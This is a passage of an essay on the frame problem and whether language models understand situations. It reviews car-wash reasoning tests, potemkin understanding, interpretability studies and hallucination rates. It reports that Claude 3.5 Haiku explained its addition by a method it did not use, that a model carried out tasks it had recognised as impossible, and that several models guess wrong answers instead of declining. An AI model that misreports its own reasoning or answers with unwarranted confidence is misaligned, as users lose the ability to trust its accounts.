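The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the problem went deeper than slow deduction. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is and can leave its record of the teapot alone, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. No list made in advance could cover all such cases, because in Fodor's view any belief may be relevant to any other, as when a result from one scientific field overturns a theory in another. He called the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem" and regarded it as a fundamental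 barrier to explaining human belief as computation.

Fodor wanted to know how a machine could work out by itself that bananas and mandolins were the two things to look up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that search engines don't answer this question. They can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has typed in the two words.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, argued that a machine could never begin to apply rules of relevance. What matters about taking the cup depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. But the robot must pick out relevant features to recognise the context, and it needs a wider context to know which features are relevant.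 Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

He thought that people escape the regress because they are always involved in a situation, rather than selecting facts about it from outside. A carpenter driving a nail doesn't review the properties of hammers, because skill and involvement in the work make the right things stand out. As *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) summarises the diagnosis, the frame problem comes partly from the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

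Dreyfus's description fits the interpreter well, but it doesn't explain how a brain makes the right things stand out. Dennett complained about philosophers who, when asked how a magician saws a lady in half, reply that he only makes it look that way, and that explaining how he does so isn't their job. The complaint seems fair against Dreyfus too.

Fodor and Dreyfus mainly had in mind machines that store facts as sentences and reason about them by rule. Language models don't work that way. Training, rather than rules of relevance, determines how strongly each earlier word affects what comes next. A model doesn't get stuck like R2D1, because it never draws up a list of implications to ignore. In this respect it is closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than the older programs were, though it acquired the skill mostly from text. Models also connect bananas with mandolins when a question calls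 for it, which makes it harder to argue that no computation could draw on whatever is relevant. But they could still make R1's mistake of having a fact without using it.

### Walking to the car wash

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on a version of the wide problem. The model plays a city guide and gets ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, mimosa is in bloom, trains are running late, and an apartment building may collapse at any moment. It has to say which facts affect the route to the library. Then the path near the café closes and the visitor asks to go on to a museum by train, so the train delays become relevant. Each model made five attempts, which Oka marked out of 60, and several commercial models did consistently well.

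The test leaves out much of the difficulty because the prompt lists the candidate facts and states that some can be ignored. In most situations the decisive fact isn't on a list. A three-sentence question that spread on social media in February 2026 is harder in this way. A man wants to get his car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the man who posted it tried four chat assistants, and all four told him to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The models had this information, just as R1 had the bomb's location, but didn't use it to answer the question.

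Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined the mistake in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computed log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive) at each step. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, this difference would stay below zero at every distance. In all seven models, it fell as the distance grew, following the same pattern as for a trip to a coffee shop but shifted towards driving. The need to bring the car counted as one consideration among several, and a short distance could outweigh it. Six models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

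The seventh model gave the right answer throughout. But its preference also changed with distance, and it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. It seems to have got the car wash right because it tends to recommend driving.

A test that asks only questions with a hidden requirement can't expose this, so Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, one small edit removes the requirement, for example by changing the item someone has to transport from a couch to a lamp. They measured how often a model chose the more demanding action when the requirement applied (*p*<sub>A</sub>) and when it didn't (*p*<sub>R</sub>), then subtracted *p*<sub>R</sub> from *p*<sub>A</sub>. A model that always answers "drive" would get every question with the requirement right, but its difference would be zero.

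| | Requirement applies (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Requirement removed (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best of the ten models did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine did worse. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the raters' agreement also decided which pairs went into the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often applied one that wasn't there. This fault differs from R1's and could be just as serious in an adviser. Questions in which something has to be physically present remained the hardest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

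Irrelevant detail makes it harder for models to pick out the facts that matter. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under the sea, and added numbers to each that could tempt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the impossibility and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the twelve did so in under 30%. The more distracting numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. These percentages are a poor measure of how models perform in everyday use, because the researchers kept the items that had made a strong model fail.

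In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible and carried it out anyway. Models that had gone along with an impossible request could often supply the relevant fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the surrounding task. This fits Dennett's point that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

Wu and colleagues report that a short added instruction closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues had less success with three general instructions, such as to list the conditions that the goal depends on. They tried each instruction with four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved the difference between *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub>, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's difference from 0.84 to about 0.53,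 because the model began to infer requirements that did not exist. The two findings may be compatible, because every item in Wu and colleagues' test contains a trap, so an instruction that merely makes a model answer as if there were a trap more often would raise its score.

The surrounding text also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt. The model did much worse when the same structure was inside a long prompt written for a commercial product, answering correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

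None of these experiments includes the models released in autumn 2026. Those models probably do better, since newer versions did better in Wu and colleagues' results. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5. It is hard to guess from two comparisons how much better the autumn models would do.

### Situations without precedent

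Almost everyone who writes about car washes assumes the car is there, but a model has at least been trained on a great deal of text about cars. Yufik and Malhotra are more interested in situations unlike anything in the past. They argue that learning picks up which things tend to occur together, while understanding builds mental models "uprooted" from those statistics, which can relate things that seldom or never occur together. Their example is the phrase "hats on cats", which we understand without having seen a cat in a hat. The example is weaker now than it was in 2021, because a model trained on text can describe a cat in a hat.

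In Yufik and Malhotra's theory, brains do this by organizing neurons into groups that act together. If *N* neurons can each be on or off, they have 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible configurations, but if they form *m* groups, they have only 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Ten separate neurons have 1,024 configurations, while the same neurons in five groups have 32. Grouping lets the brain make decisions faster and with less work, but the wrong groups can hide the answer. Yufik and Malhotra think understanding is largely the effort of regrouping neurons.

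On their account, Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson in 2009, first paired the aircraft with the airport in New Jersey, then forcibly paired it with the river. He had no time to deduce side effects one by one. He went back and forth between what the aircraft could do and how the river ran, until thinking of a spot on the water brought to mind the manoeuvre needed to reach it. Investigators later put four pilots who knew the whole scenario in advance into a simulator. All four landed when they could react at once but crashed when they had to wait 30 seconds, the time Sullenberger had taken to assess the situation and decide.

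The French generals of 1940 failed in the opposite way. They correctly predicted that the German army would not break through the fortifications of the Maginot Line, but it went around them. The generals had considered that it might attack through Belgium, but convinced themselves that it would not. Yufik and Malhotra blame mental models formed in the trenches of the previous war, and note that more reasoning within such a model only makes it more rigid.

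This is a persuasive account of what goes wrong, and it also fits the crew of the USS Stark, who disregarded an attacking aircraft in 1987. The neuroscience is more speculative, and it does not explain why the river came to Sullenberger's mind rather than any of the many other things below him. Yufik and Malhotra acknowledge this difficulty, which is the frame problem again.

Their claim that only humans can cope with the unprecedented is easier to test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a player into small game-like worlds without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and how the world works, make a plan, and change it when it fails. Scoring compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so a player who tries everything scores poorly. At its release, people solved the games reliably and no leading model reached 1%, as Particle.news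 reported in *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

That gap has closed. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to execute a solution, so it did not succeed by brute force.

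Smaller models still do poorly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from November, scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC tests, which consist of static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games. Success in the games seems to depend partly on memory. GPT-5.6 Sol held the old record of 7.8%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes that low score to the official test setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a much better result when it let the model keep its reasoning. A player that forgets why it made its last move can't relate that move to the next one, which is roughly Yufik and Malhotra's point about holding two observations in memory together.

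These scores make it hard to maintain that only humans can handle unfamiliar situations. Developers could practise on the public games, but a player still has to work out the rules of each new one. The games don't test the part of the problem that worried Fodor, because anything that could bear on the rules will appear on one small screen. Over New York, Sullenberger's checklist and training pointed to restarting the engines or reaching a runway, and he had to think of the river himself.

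## What tests and internal inspection show about language models

A near-perfect score on unfamiliar games shows that a model can work out new rules, but not how it does so or whether the ability would carry over to a market square. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test children. In one classic test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. A child who answers "chocolate" can keep track of a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5, an early language model, passed tests of this kind. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model still answered as if the person would believe the label.

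The original pass was therefore weak evidence that the model tracks beliefs, because a model that had absorbed many retellings of the test would probably say "chocolate" too. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that use language models as stand-ins for people, where a model can reproduce a human pattern of behaviour by a mechanism that has nothing in common with the human one.

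The failure was also hard to interpret. Pi and colleagues, whose work Keller and Eisenmann describe, found that many of the errors on Ullman's versions disappeared once the text spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may have lacked a fact about bags rather than a concept of belief.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues formalize this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of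 interpretations people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if the only *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself.

A model's misreadings may lie outside *F*<sub>h</sub>, in which case the model could answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", but when asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

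To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to say whether an example fitted the concept, to produce an example under some constraint, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students and behavioural scientists supplied or labelled much of the material. The models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. They misclassified about 27% of the examples. The researchers reported this as a failure rate of 0.55 because guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 equal chance.

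Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it, since plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in real life. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. They are less convincing on whether the models failed because the tasks were hard. They give examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but don't report human scores on the same test. Some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people might disagree about those.

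The same study also tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, where 1 is chance level, and o3-mini scored 0.03. In a second, automated test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. GPT-4o did better than most on this test, with a rate of 0.46, and o3-mini did worse, with 0.66. If both tests measured the same lack of understanding, they should rank the models more similarly. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves the published rates to get plain error rates, so GPT-4o's 0.46 becomes 0.23, which is still a lot of self-contradiction. The experiments give good reason not to assume that a model can apply a concept because it can define it, but it is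 hard to say how large this gap is compared with people's.

Later models show a similar gap on different tests, though it is much smaller in the best of them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people living under constraints. It scored each model from 1 to 5 on how well it grasped the person's situation and on how well it reasoned about what the person could do in it. The second score was lower for all 15 models, by 24% on average, but by only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which fell from 4.41 to 4.17. The second score may be lower partly because the second task is harder. *How Far Are We?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical modelling contests, where models scored highest at identifying and formulating the problem and steadily lower at solving it, writing the code and analysing the results.

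*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that correctly explain how to compare two decimal numbers and then compare them wrongly, and attributes this to the architecture of language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap" and mentions a practical workaround in which the model writes its method as a program and the computer runs it. This works well for decimals, but no such program exists for deciding what a closed bakery means.

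### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Definitions come from text that a model may have memorised. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this by training a network of their own on planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, which predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

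*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits ends up with anything like it.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, turned each into a sequence of coordinates and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The network predicted accurately even for solar systems it had never seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

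The researchers then retrained the network slightly to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy for a network that was already using Newton's law, because the masses, distances and velocities that determine the next position also determine the force. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. Next, they retrained it on thousands of solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance.

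As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple method to predict the same forces from the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the task was possible and the search worked. Retraining the network from scratch on simpler two-body systems didn't help. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that gave good predictions but didn't transfer to a new question.

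They also tried three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though multiplying each known value by the squared distance from the sun would have shown that the product hardly changed. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law if asked, so this looks like the mistake of Dennett's robot R1, which had the fact it needed and didn't use it. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

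In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate token, like a word. Nothing in this encoding indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and the network never fully learned which bins were adjacent. Without a good representation of space, a network can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

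Liu and colleagues instead gave their own network plain coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then examined it with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted to match some quantity, and its *R*² is close to 1 if the quantity can be read off almost perfectly. A network that could see the last 100 positions resembled Kepler's model of orbits, and probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse (*R*² about 0.998) much better than the force (about 0.9). A network that could see only the last two resembled Newton's model, and probes recovered the force better, with an *R*² of about 0.999.

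The Kepler network made better predictions over long stretches because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, so it would have scored higher on a test of accuracy. But an ellipse fitted to the old orbit wouldn't help predict where the planet would go if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, whereas the force law would. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They kept the sun's mass constant, which also made the force easier to find than in the original study.

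### The Othello board

The probes in the orbit studies are a simple tool of mechanistic interpretability, research that identifies the internal computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. One of its best-known early results is about Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc and turns over any of the opponent's discs that this traps in a line between two of the player's own.

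In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, each given only as the name of a square. The training data did not include the layout of the board, the two colours of the discs, or the fact that discs could change colour. The network learned to continue a game with a legal move almost every time.

The researchers next trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from the network's internal numbers, partway through a game, whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were nearly always right. This doesn't prove that the network uses the board, because a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the output. To test whether it does, they changed the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the rest of the computation run. The network now proposed moves that were legal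 on the altered board, even though the moves it had been given led to a different one. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, so the network can't have been looking up positions it had memorised.

A probe's results depend partly on whether researchers know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues mention that later researchers got different results from the same kind of probe when they described the board by whose turn it was rather than as black and white.

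Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, with less favourable results. When they retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to do what its original training rewarded. Training on moves still helped with other tasks. After some further training, a network trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never been trained on games.

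### From Dallas to Austin

Othello is a simple case, with one board and a few rules. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital".

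Looking at single neurons doesn't settle this. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains that the researchers got around this problem by training a second network to reproduce the first one's computation with units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these units, which they call features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Because the features' contributions are added together, the researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This gives a graph with millions of connections, which they prune to the few that account for most of the answer.

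In the pruned graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features that lead the model to name a capital to produce "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses about the model were partly right.

The graph is a hypothesis about what causes what, and Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the middle step. They replaced the features for Texas with those for California and left the word "Dallas" in the prompt. The model's answer became "Sacramento". If the model had relied on the shortcut alone, this replacement should not have changed its answer.

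Another of their examples is closer to assessing a situation. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and had to name the one other symptom to ask about. It suggested problems with her vision. The text named no disease, but the graph showed the model reaching its answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can disturb vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis, a bile duct problem. The interpreter does much the same when she hears about the empty square, considers that an attack may be coming and checks whether the bakery is open.

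A graph of this kind covers one answer to one question. The second network only approximates the first, so some of the computation ends up in "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Still, a graph of the patrol's question could show whether the closed bakery contributed to the answer.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort such findings into three tiers of understanding. They too take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. Each tier corresponds to a different kind of connection inside the model.

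In conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input named it, described it, mentioned it in another language or showed a picture of it. The feature responded most strongly only to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature evidently helped produce what the model wrote.

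State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track as those facts change. That Dallas is in Texas is another such fact. The Othello network's representation of the board, which it updates at every move, also seems to be this kind of understanding.

A model reaches principled understanding when it replaces a store of memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them. The standard example is a small network that learned to add on a clock face. For a long time it seemed only to memorise its training examples. A researcher went on holiday and left it training, and by the time they came back it could solve sums it had never seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does it. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and it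 does this on several circles that turn at different speeds *k*. On a clock with *p* hours, it scores each candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* roughly as

score(*c*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

Five hours after nine o'clock, a twelve-hour clock shows two. On the slowest circle (*k* = 1), the right answer, 2, scores 1, and the wrong answer 3 scores nearly as much, 0.87. The circle with *k* = 5 adds 1 to the right answer's score and −0.87 to the wrong one's, so the totals are 2 and 0. Larger models use similar circles. To find the month eight months after June, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 in a group of 28 neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February.

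This wouldn't persuade Searle, since the man in his Chinese room could compute cosines on paper. It matters more for the flood simulation, which contained a model of how water behaves, though most people wouldn't say it understood floods. If a language model has a feature for preeclampsia and suppressing it changes the answer, the language model is using its internal model to select the next question. That is more than containing the right information, but whether it amounts to grasping the internal model depends on what else one takes "grasping" to require. Beckmann and Queloz add that memorised phrases and crude shortcuts continue to operate after better mechanisms form.

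### Many mechanisms, one answer

Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 paper focuses on this mixture. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, some expert and others mistaken, and adds its own. At the end, the jury still has to return one verdict. Each day represents a layer of the model, and the notes represent the vectors passed between layers. They call this condition "polyphony".

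To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway that estimates the sum as somewhere near 92 and another that determines only that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model didn't use it. If a model explains to the patrol leader why it thinks the residents expect an attack, its explanation may also be sensible but unrelated to how it reached the answer.

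A language model can reach the right answer through a bad mechanism. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and it did so reliably. Inspection showed that it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews. Changing an actor's name often reversed the classification.

A model can also give a wrong answer despite having a good mechanism. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns taken by taxis in Manhattan. It performed badly when they forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a third colleague later found an accurate map inside the same network. The network went wrong because it located the taxi on that map too weakly on unfamiliar routes. In other models a sound mechanism works, but worse ones override it.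 Some language models that failed at balancing brackets went from almost no correct answers to nearly 100% when researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms the models already had. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning, which sometimes reasoned their way to the right answer under pressure to change it and then gave another.

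Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", a combination of internal mechanisms that reflects how things in the subject depend on one another. The case has to activate that combination, the model has to apply it correctly, and it has to control the output. The combination can differ from case to case. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general these mechanisms are) from its "hold" (how reliably they determine what the model does). On this account, GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme may have had enough depth for it to explain rhyme and notice its own mistake, but little hold over the verse it wrote. Mancoridis and colleagues' results fit this reading as well as their own, because tests of behaviour can't distinguish a missing mechanism from one that is present but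 didn't control the output.

### Whether reliability is enough

Queloz and Beckmann argue against three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" apply words like "understanding" to models just as they would to people, and so expect a model that can explain something to be able to do it. "Deflationists" hold that models only match patterns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a moderate version of this view, allowing that some systems may have a form of understanding but attributing their outputs mainly to "computational pattern processing". "Indifferentists" think it doesn't matter whether models understand, as long as their outputs are good.

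They reply to the deflationists that matrix multiplication and pattern matching produce both the good answers and the terrible ones. Anyone who has to tell them apart needs to know whether the patterns a model matches reflect the causes of a disease or just the way people write about it. That distinction serves many of the purposes that the word "understanding" used to serve. This seems right, although a deflationist could accept it and still deny that models understand the way people do.

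The indifferentists, who reject the concept of understanding, are harder to answer. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but she can't tell from the score whether this patient is among the other 5%. Checking its results on similar patients doesn't settle this, because which patients count as similar depends on which disease this one has, and she is using the model to identify that disease. She needs to know something about the model that holds for both the old cases and the new one, such as whether its answers depend on the right causes or stay the same when the question is reworded. Philosophers have proposed these properties as marks of understanding, so anyone who rejects the concept ends up reintroducing it under another name.

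This is a good argument against trusting a score. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) supports it with evidence that models with similar accuracy can lead researchers to different scientific conclusions. The film-review classifier would also have seemed accurate until it was given reviews of films with different actors.

The argument less clearly refutes someone who cares only about reliability, provided they mean reliability in cases that might still come up as well as those already counted. Such a person can accept internal inspection as further evidence of how the model will behave. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's own definition, which counts mechanisms as sound only if they would reliably meet the standard of correctness when given control. Understanding in their sense is very close to reliability plus a reason to expect it to continue. They don't insist on the word "understanding", so little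 of the dispute may remain.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and their experience with a great many patients justified doing so. But that sort of trust is weakest for an unusual patient, whom the experience doesn't cover, and Queloz and Beckmann's doctor asked for help because the patient was unusual. The patrol has the same problem, since past experience doesn't cover this Thursday either.

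The doctor can't trace circuits between appointments, and most of the detailed findings come from models much smaller than those she would use. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that she try the model on unfamiliar cases, change details that shouldn't matter and then details that should, and check whether it can both explain a procedure and carry it out. These all test outputs, as the paired questions about couches and lamps do, so an indifferentist could run every one of them. Having looked inside some models helps by suggesting which details to change.

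### Proofs and guesses

In mathematics, a reader often doesn't need a view on what a model understands. In March, *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested models on writing computer-checkable proofs for graduate-level problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, managed 33.5%. *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did much of the rest. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

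To accept this result, a reader has to trust the checker and understand the statement at the end, but doesn't have to trust Claude or read the 17 million lines. The proof shows that a model can do more than recombine arguments people have already written down, because nobody had written down an argument that worked. It is hard to see how imitating the style of proofs could produce such a long chain of correct steps. This is strong evidence of understanding in mathematics, in the functional sense of using information appropriately.

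A short proof may be even better evidence of understanding than a long one, because it leaves less room for brute force. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, the paper constructs a counterexample, and proof checkers passed a formal version.

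These successes are weaker evidence of how models perform in subjects without a checker. A model that works with Lean learns when a proof fails and can try again, and the public sees the attempt that worked. The patrol gets one answer and finds out whether it was right by walking across the square. It also can't rely on another model to check the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models built to judge reasoning, using solutions that reached the right answer by a faulty argument. The models judged 41.6% to 67.8% of these correctly. They were good at noticing circular arguments, but when a step was missing they were right only 18% to 49% of the time.

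When an answer can't be checked, it would help if models declined to answer when they didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often they guess. Of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts the share where the model gave a wrong answer rather than none. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

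The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both this rate and how much the model knows. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40 and declines to answer the rest. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers its user sees are wrong. The second has a rate of 4%, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. If the first model states all its answers with the same confidence, its user can't tell which are wrong.

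Models near the top of the same rankings differ widely in this respect, which suggests that knowing a lot and knowing where one's knowledge stops are fairly separate abilities. Some of the difference may come from how developers reward an honest "I don't know" in training, and the test settings also varied. A low rate doesn't prove that a model has much insight into itself, since a cautious model could also get one by declining some questions it could have answered.

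A model can also fail to notice that a question has no answer. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested whether models report the gaps in published medical grading schemes or fill them in without saying so. England's scheme for grading damage to the retina, for example, has no grade for one kind of deposit. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next graded it R1 when it answered at once and R0 when it reasoned first, and it didn't report the missing grade either time. Reasoning made this model fill in fewer gaps overall. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 filled in far fewer than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, which filled in most of them even when it reasoned. Opus 5.5 was therefore relatively good at reporting gaps in a text it was given, although it guessed on half of the factual questions it couldn't answer. A patrol leader would need it both to report gaps in a text and to admit when it doesn't know a fact, because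 some of what matters about the market is in the patrol's notes and some of it, like the habits of the bakery, may not be written down anywhere.

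## Whether situation awareness is a state or a process

Endsley treats situation awareness as a kind of knowledge, so on her view a patrol leader who believes a language model's correct answer about the market has some. Other researchers think it is at least partly the activity of finding out, and the leader has done almost none of that. According to the review *State-of-Science*, the term was hardly used before the late 1980s, and researchers have argued over what it refers to for most of the time since. How they define it affects what they test, and engineers use the tests to choose between cockpit and control room designs.

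### Awareness as knowledge
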